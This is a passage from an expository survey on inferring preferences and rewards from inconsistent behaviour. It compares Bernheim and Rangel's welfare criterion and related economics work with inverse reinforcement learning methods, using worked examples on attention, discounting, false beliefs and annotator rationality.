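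An analyst could get the same result from a feasible set by assuming that the person has one true ranking and follows it under at least one condition, but might do anything under the others. Every ranking the person displays is then feasible, because they might have been following their true ranking when they displayed it. In the lunch example, the feasible rankings are fruit–yoghurt–cake and fruit–cake–yoghurt, and P\* consists of the comparisons they share.

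This explains why more data can make P\* less informative. Under a fixed behavioural model, a new observation can only shrink the feasible set. Adding a condition to P\* is more like adding a candidate model to a union, which can only remove conclusions. If the person once chooses cake over fruit after a bad night's sleep, P\* no longer ranks fruit above cake.

In the two-option example, an analyst who assumed optimality concluded from one exception in 1,000 that the options were equally good. If the exception happened under a different ancillary condition, P\* leaves the options unranked, which is a much weaker conclusion.

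The analogy does not extend to what the results mean. A feasible set is wrong if it does not contain the true reward, whereas Bernheim and Rangel do not assume that a true ranking exists. They define x as better for the person than y when x P\* y, so one can object to the definition but not show that it gets a true ranking wrong. P\* also exists however erratic the choices are, but a feasible set can be empty, which refutes the assumed model of the demonstrator.

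### Which choices count

P\* still depends on assumptions about behaviour. The first is that choices are a guide to welfare unless there is a reason to think otherwise. For someone who reliably chose what they liked least, P\* would be exactly backwards. In 2016, Bernheim stated the assumption explicitly, as a premise that people try to choose what they judge best for their own well-being. The restricted families of behavioural models needed the same assumption about direction.

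The second assumption is about which choices to set aside. Bernheim and Rangel apply P\* only within a "welfare-relevant domain", the situations whose choices the analyst has decided to respect. Excluding a situation can add rankings but never removes one, so an analyst who wants a more definite answer has an incentive to exclude more situations.

Bernheim and Rangel consider several rules for resolving conflicts between a person's choices. One is to follow whatever the person chooses most often, but the count depends on how the analyst divides up the conditions, and the person may understand the options best in a rare condition. Another is to ask the person which of their choices to respect. This doesn't resolve the conflict, because the answer is also a choice made under particular conditions.

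Their preferred reason for setting a choice aside is that the person misunderstood the options. They call such a choice a mistake if it contradicts the person's choices in situations that are not suspect. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left and step in front of traffic coming from the right. An analyst can set that choice aside without a theory of the visitors' preferences, but needs some knowledge of what they noticed.

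Bernheim gives a less obvious case from an experiment with Ambuehl and Lusardi. One asset is $10 that grows by 6% a day for 15 days, and the other pays $24 in 15 days. They are worth almost the same, but someone might pay up to $15 for the first and $20 for the second. The two prices alone don't show which one is mistaken, so P\* only places the value between $15 and $20. If the person then fails a test on compound interest, the analyst can set aside the choices about the first asset and conclude that the value is $20.

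Choosing a welfare-relevant domain therefore means adopting part of a behavioural model. The analyst has to say where choices reflect what the person wants, but doesn't have to explain what causes the errors elsewhere.

### Options the person never notices

If someone never notices y when x is available, they never choose y over x, so x P\* y holds even if they prefer y. Caplin (2016) writes in *Measuring and Modeling Attention* that standard choice data "conflate utilities and perceptions".

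Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, show that this can happen in an ordinary supermarket. A shopper likes product D best, then A, then C, then B, but visits only the first aisle, which holds two products. A and B come in boxes too large to share an aisle. The store always puts B and C in the first aisle when they are in stock, and puts D there only if there is room left.

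| In stock | In the first aisle | The shopper buys |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | B | B |
| A, B, C, D | B, C | C |
| A, C, D | A, C | A |
| A, D | A, D | D |

Whenever B is in stock, A is in the second aisle, so the shopper never buys A. B P\* A therefore holds, although the shopper prefers A to B.

Masatlioglu and colleagues recover the right order without knowing about the aisles. They assume that removing a product the shopper hasn't noticed doesn't change which products the shopper notices. When B sells out, the shopper switches from C to A, so they must have noticed B before and preferred C to B. When C sells out too, the shopper switches from A to D, so they must have noticed C and preferred A to C. The shopper therefore prefers A to B.

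Masatlioglu and colleagues use a union over models, accepting a ranking only if it holds in every combination of preferences and attention that fits the choices. Without their assumption about attention, any preferences would fit the choices.

The assumption isn't always true, since clearing away products that a shopper ignored might still help them notice something else. But P\* can depend on an even stronger one. Suppose someone chooses a from {a, b}, b from {b, c}, c from {a, c} and a from {a, b, c}:

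| Approach | What follows from the four choices |
|---|---|
| The person notices everything and follows one ranking | No ranking fits |
| P\* over all four choices | a is above b, and b is above c |
| Limited attention, as in *Revealed Attention* | a is above b |

The extra conclusion under P\*, that b is better than c, is justified only if the person noticed c when choosing b.

### Inferring preferences from a stated process

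Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, come closest to the feasible-set approach. They assume that a person has one true ranking but displays different rankings on different occasions. A distortion function D maps each true ranking to the set of rankings the person might display. A ranking is consistent with the data if D maps it to a set that contains every displayed ranking. D corresponds to the behavioural model in inverse reinforcement learning, and the set of consistent rankings corresponds to the feasible reward set.

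In one example, a person sees options a, b and c in alphabetical order. Their choices follow the ranking c–a–b on Mondays and a–c–b on Fridays. P\* ranks both a and c above b but doesn't rank a against c.

Rubinstein and Salant consider the conjecture that the person satisfices, taking the first option that is good enough, or the best available if none is. On Mondays the person passes over a to reach c, so a isn't good enough that day and c is better. The person also chooses a over b on Mondays, so a must be better than b. The only true ranking consistent with these choices is c–a–b. On Fridays the person has lower standards and stops at a.

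The conjecture is testable. In another version of satisficing, a person who finds nothing good enough takes the last option they saw. The data refute this version, because such a person would choose b from {a, b} on Mondays.

A different conjecture is that people make small errors, swapping only options that are next to each other in their true ranking. If someone ranks three political parties Left–Centre–Right on one occasion and Centre–Right–Left on another, the only consistent true ranking is Centre–Left–Right, which they never gave.

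Rubinstein and Salant recommend keeping every ranking that is consistent with at least one unrefuted conjecture, which means taking a union over models. For the Monday and Friday choices, small errors are consistent with both c–a–b and a–c–b, so an analyst who considers both small errors and satisficing plausible can no longer conclude that c is better than a. The analyst is left with exactly the comparisons in P\*.

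A model can also imply the opposite of P\*. Suppose someone ranks four options c–b–a–d on one occasion and d–b–a–c on another. They place b above a both times, so b P\* a. Suppose also that whenever this person reverses two options, they reverse each of them with every option between them in the true ranking. If the true ranking were c–b–a–d, placing a above c on the second occasion would mean also placing a above b, which they didn't do. Rubinstein and Salant show that only c–a–b–d and d–a–b–c are consistent with both observations, and a is better than b in each. P\* differs because neither displayed ranking is the true one.

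In *Welfare economics and bounded rationality* (2014), Manzini and Mariotti also argue for using models when people choose inconsistently, though they acknowledge that models have their own problems.

### Bernheim's replies

Bernheim's 2016 paper accepts that a model is useful when good evidence supports it, but argues that such evidence is often lacking. Several models usually fit the same choices, and when one predicts badly, its supporters can adjust it instead of giving it up.

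Even a model that perfectly predicts a person's choices may not be enough to determine what is good for them. Bernheim imagines two economists who agree that a person first discards options that score too low on one scale and then picks the highest scorer on another, but who interpret the scales differently. One thinks the first scale measures value and the second measures how noticeable an option is, so the person takes the most noticeable option that is good enough. The other thinks the reverse, so the person takes the best option they notice. The economists make identical predictions but disagree about which options are better. This is a more realistic case of the theorem that any reward fits some planner.

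Bernheim also doubts that true preferences exist. People may weigh the different aspects of an option only when they have to choose, and may do so differently in different contexts. If so, two conflicting choices don't show that either is a mistake. Bernheim makes this objection to a study by Chetty, Looney and Kroft, who found that shoppers buy less when price tags include sales tax. The researchers treated purchases made without tax on the tag as mistakes, but their survey showed that shoppers knew about the tax. Seeing it on the tag may have changed what shoppers cared about.

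The supermarket is a harder case for P\* because the shopper really overlooks something. If the analyst also observes the shopper choosing A when A and B are side by side, B no longer ranks above A. If the analyst then sets aside the supermarket choices as inattentive, A correctly ranks above B. Masatlioglu and colleagues acknowledge that Bernheim and Rangel had already said to take known misperceptions into account. This answers the objection only if the analyst knows about the aisles. With sales records alone, P\* wrongly ranks B above A, and correcting the ranking requires an assumption about attention.

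Bernheim is suspicious of preferences that no setting could reveal. If someone never orders salad, an economist could say that they prefer it but always act from habit. Bernheim sees no reason to believe this unless some situation would break the habit. That is a sensible rule for judging explanations, but a person may well have preferences that the available records do not show.

Later researchers have often modeled the errors. *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* (Rees-Jones, 2024) describes a growing body of work that models both people's welfare and the causes of their unwise choices, including false beliefs.

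An analyst can use both approaches and report how their results differ. Bernheim suggests repeating the analysis under different views of which choices to respect. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes a similar practice in econometrics, where researchers start with very weak assumptions, find every parameter value that fits the data, and report how each further assumption narrows the range. For the Monday and Friday choices, such a report would show that a and c are both better than b under either conjecture, and that c is better than a only if the analyst rules out small errors.

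## Evidence that can narrow down the behavioural model

An analyst who narrows a family of behavioural models by assumption may be wrong. Some kinds of evidence can justify a narrower family, but each requires its own assumption, because a single policy rules out almost no models and an unrestricted set of planners can explain any behaviour.

### Fixing the noise level

An analyst can't separate the noise parameter β from the scale of the reward by watching choices alone, and watching more behaviour of the same kind doesn't help. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) notes the same ambiguity in competitive games.

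Observing the demonstrator on a task with a known reward helps narrow down the behavioural model. Suppose the demonstrator in the two-option example first plays a game where one button is worth 0.5 more than the other, and presses the better one 73% of the time. The log-odds are 1, so β is 2. If the same person then waits for y 80% of the time, 0.9y − x must be 0.693. The game therefore reduces the feasible set to a line, whereas almost the whole square was feasible when β was unknown and possibly negative. It also shows that this person tends to choose what is better for them.

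The analyst can also calibrate β within the original task by adding a known bonus to x. If a bonus of 0.5 lowers the share of waiting from 80% to 60%, β is about 1.96. A bonus of 1 should then lower it to 36%, so a person who still waits 55% of the time doesn't fit the Boltzmann model. With this method, the analyst doesn't have to reuse a β estimated in another task, but does have to know what the bonus is worth to the demonstrator.

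Economists often assume they know the reward of one action in every state, which removes the ambiguity that potential shaping leaves. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls this assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong value still fits the behaviour perfectly. For example, if β = 1 and the demonstrator waits 80% of the time, setting x to −0.7 gives y = 0.76 and setting x to −1 gives y = 0.43, and both pairs fit the behaviour.

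When the rewards are known, researchers can also infer a demonstrator's beliefs. The survey describes a study of professional tennis players that assumed a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could infer how each player thought serve direction affected the chance of winning.

### Learning the whole planner

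A noise level can't describe someone who procrastinates or misjudges risks. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the demonstrator's entire planner from tasks with known rewards.

Shah and colleagues simulated twelve demonstrators on 14-by-14 grids with walls. One was optimal, and five had systematic biases: two kinds of inconsistent discounting, short-sightedness, and too much or too little confidence about where a move would lead. The other six were noisy versions of these. They trained a neural network on 7,000 examples to reproduce a demonstrator's policy from the map and the reward. They then held the network fixed and searched for rewards that would make it produce each of 1,000 new policies.

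A second method used no known rewards. It assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal, so it started with a network trained to plan optimally, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

The table gives the reward an agent earned by planning with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Method | Six demonstrators without noise | Six noisy demonstrators | All twelve |
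|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to imitate an optimal demonstrator | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network trained to imitate a Boltzmann demonstrator | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Planner and rewards learned together, from a near-optimal start | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| The same, without the near-optimal start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact near-optimal planner, no learning | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

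Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning the planner was much smaller than the loss from using a network that only approximates planning. Their figures support this for demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner did best even though it ignored the biases. But for noisy demonstrators, the exact planner earned about half as much reward as the learned one.

The version of the method without a near-optimal start inferred almost useless rewards. Yet on new maps it predicted an optimal demonstrator's moves 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the version with one. An analyst who chose between them by predictive accuracy would have picked the version with the worse rewards.

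Applying a planner from one task to another assumes that the demonstrator plans the same way in both. Shah and colleagues call this assumption "very strong", because people may have different rules of thumb for different kinds of task.

### Going straight from behaviour to reward

*Supervised Reward Inference* infers rewards without modelling the planner. For each training task, a network receives recordings of behaviour and a sample of states labelled with their true rewards, and learns to predict the reward of any state from the recordings. The demonstrator need not have visited the labelled states.

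*Supervised Reward Inference* proves that, with unlimited data, the prediction converges to the average reward across all the tasks in which demonstrators would behave as observed. As with reward centroids, the best policy for this average earns the most reward in expectation. The proof assumes bounded returns, a network that can represent the right answer, training that finds it, and labels that cover the whole state space. New tasks must also come from the same distribution as the training tasks.

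This distribution acts as a prior over rewards. Suppose the training rewards are spread evenly over the square and all demonstrators are optimal. For a demonstrator who always waits, the method then returns the average of the feasible half, about x = −0.37, y = 0.30. This average doesn't show how widely the rewards in that half vary.

In the main experiments, a simulated robot arm learned from 1,280 training tasks. In one test, the demonstrators only reached towards the goal and never picked up the object that the robot was supposed to move there. An agent trained on the inferred rewards still closed 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress.

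The method also worked when demonstrators consistently reached for the wrong place, because the network could learn to undo the error. Demonstrators don't need to be near-optimal, or even to favour better actions, because the network can learn from the labels which way behaviour and reward are related. For every type of demonstrator on Shah and colleagues' grids, the method did at least as well as the planner learned from known rewards.

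However, it can need a lot of labels. When demonstrators circled the wrong place in the object-moving task, agents closed 78% of the distance after training on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each, but only 2% with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states each. If the labels missed part of the state space, agents sometimes exploited places that the network wrongly rated highly.

All these demonstrators were computer programs, so their rewards were known with certainty and their behaviour followed the same rules in training and testing. People behave less consistently, and many discount hyperbolically, that is, steeply over short delays and more gently over longer ones. The economists Enke and Graeber found that discounting is more hyperbolic when a decision is more complex, so a pattern measured with simple questions may not hold for complex ones. If only the noise level changes between tasks,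 the analyst can still rank policies correctly, but a change in how people discount can reverse the ranking.

### Behaviour that no reward explains

Observing someone in several situations can refute a behavioural model even when none of their rewards are known. Shah and colleagues give a classic example. People typically prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but a month later some of them take $100 immediately instead of $110 the next day.

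In the two-option example, a person who strictly prefers x now to y one step later must have x > γy. If the same person strictly prefers y when both rewards are delayed by k more steps, then γ^(k+1) y > γ^k x, and dividing by γ^k gives γy > x. No rewards satisfy both conditions for any discount factor between 0 and 1, so the union of the feasible sets over all those discount factors is empty.

The preferences have to be strict, because someone with x = γy is indifferent in both situations and could choose either option each time. If γ is unknown, such ties are possible in a quarter of the square. The analyst can rule out a tie by showing that the person takes x now even when y comes with a small bonus, provided the person values the bonus.

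Adding noise to exponential discounting doesn't explain preference reversals either. The log-odds of choosing x are β(x − γy) without the extra delay and βγ^k(x − γy) with it, so they have the same sign. No β, positive or negative, therefore fits a person who chooses x 70% of the time without the extra delay and 30% of the time with it.

The argument requires the rewards to be the same on both occasions. Someone whose rent is due today may have a special use for $100 now. If rewards can vary arbitrarily with the date, exponential discounting can explain every reversal.

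Even when the rewards stay the same, the reversal doesn't show which model should replace exponential discounting. The person may really care more about immediate rewards. If they value money in proportion to the amount and weight a payment t days away by 1/(1 + kt), any k above 0.1 explains the choices between $100 and $110.

People who appear to discount hyperbolically may be making a mistake rather than expressing a preference. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) asked people to value payments that involved no delay but required calculations similar to discounting. The valuations showed almost the same hyperbolic pattern, although a preference for earlier money could not have caused it.

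Risk may matter too, because a later payment is often less certain. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks and compared choices made two days ahead with those made just before the work began. The workers favoured the present far more when the immediate consequence was certain.

A helper who thinks the person made a mistake would give them the $110, while one who thinks they value immediacy would give them the $100. The preference reversal rules out both the exponential model and its reversed version, but any replacement model also has a reversed version with the opposite rewards.

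### Separating goals from false beliefs

People may also choose badly because they are wrong about how the world works. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) study a person who compares short recorded paths of a robot instead of acting themselves.

In one example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. Path A leads to the left edge of a grid, and path B leads towards the treasure. The person prefers A because they wrongly believe that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure. An analyst who assumes that the person understands the grid would infer a large reward at the left edge.

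Marklund and Van Roy instead score a path by summing the rewards along it and adding V, the person's possibly wrong estimate of what will follow from the final state. A reward at the left edge counts every time the robot spends a step there, whereas a belief about the left edge counts only if the path ends there. The analyst can therefore distinguish the reward from the belief with paths that pass through the left edge and end elsewhere.

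Their theorem shows that the choices determine a reward that ranks possible futures as the person does, under two conditions:

- Some reward function represents the person's preferences over complete futures.
- The person judges every path by imagining that it continues according to one fixed set of beliefs, in which the starting point has no lasting influence.

The theorem also uses comparisons between paths that start in different states. If every path started in the same state of a deterministic environment, potential shaping would add the same amount to every score, and the choices would not reveal the shaping.

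The separation depends on the assumption that beliefs affect a score only through the final state. Marklund and Van Roy show that the separation can fail if a person with false beliefs instead judges each step by how far it falls short of the best available step. They also assume that people choose the path they prefer more than half the time. If someone chose it less than half the time, the analyst would infer the opposite reward.

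A test of the method used two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid, one of whom believed the robot could pass through walls. The method recovered the same reward from both, but needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both paths in a pair ended in the same state, because V then cancels out. The simulated people chose exactly as the model assumes, so the test doesn't show whether real people do.

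### Estimating how reliable annotators are

Developers train language models partly on annotators' comparisons of pairs of answers, and some annotators are more careful than others. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) estimate the annotators' rationality and the reward together in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*. In their model, the log-odds of preferring one answer to the other equal the difference in their rewards multiplied by the annotator's rationality, which depends on characteristics such as age or education.

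If all annotators share the same reward, we can tell from their choices who is more consistent. Someone who picks the better answer of a pair 88% of the time has log-odds of about 2, twice those of someone who picks it 73% of the time. But doubling everyone's rationality and halving the rewards would leave the choice probabilities unchanged.

To fix the scale, Liu and colleagues assume that they know part of the formula for rationality. In their simulations, an annotator with characteristic z has rationality z + z³/2 + z²/3. The method is given the coefficient of z, which is 1, and has to learn the other two. If it also had to learn the coefficient of z, the scale would again be undetermined.

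The known term also determines the sign of the rewards. Half the simulated annotators have a negative z, which makes their rationality negative, so they tend to prefer the worse answer. If the analyst had wrongly declared the known term to be −z, the same choices would fit perfectly with learned coefficients of −1/2 and −1/3 and every reward reversed.

Liu and colleagues' 95% confidence intervals contained the true values in 94.8% to 95.8% of cases, depending on the sample size. An analyst who used the wrong sign would get equally narrow intervals around the opposite rewards.

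Sharing one reward is also a substantial assumption. Under this model, an annotator who simply wants something different from an answer can look irrational.

### Judgements that behaviour cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann propose that analysts supply some normative assumptions and infer the rest from data. They point out that people routinely judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and often agree. They conclude that people already share some of these assumptions, and hope to find a minimal set.

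In an example from their appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, a very strong hand. Bob can win only if he holds one particular pair of cards, but he is betting confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the winning cards. The two rewards are exact opposites, but Alice acts sensibly given her beliefs in both cases.

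If Alice were a computer program, the analyst could inspect her code to distinguish the motives. One version of the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. This method works provided that the variables in the program mean what their names suggest, but a human brain has no named variables to inspect.

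An alternative is to watch Alice when she knows Bob's cards. If she folds a winning hand, most people would conclude that she wants Bob to win. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this works in practice, but note that it already relies on normative assumptions. Here the assumption is that Alice acts on her wishes when the situation is clear.

Calibration tasks rely on such an assumption too, because the analyst has to stipulate what the person wants. In the button game, suppose someone presses the button worth 0.5 less 73% of the time because they like its colour. An analyst who assumes they care only about the buttons' values estimates β as −2. When this person later waits 80% of the time in the two-option example, the analyst concludes that taking x now is better for them by 0.693, whereas any positive β would imply that waiting is better.

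Still, assuming that a person wants to win the money in a game is a much weaker assumption than a general theory of human rationality, and it is often reasonable. It is easiest to defend in simple, artificial tasks with clear prizes, but a planner learned from those tasks may not describe how someone chooses a career or cares for a parent. Tasks closer to those decisions would be a better guide to the planner, but the analyst is much less likely to know the reward in them.
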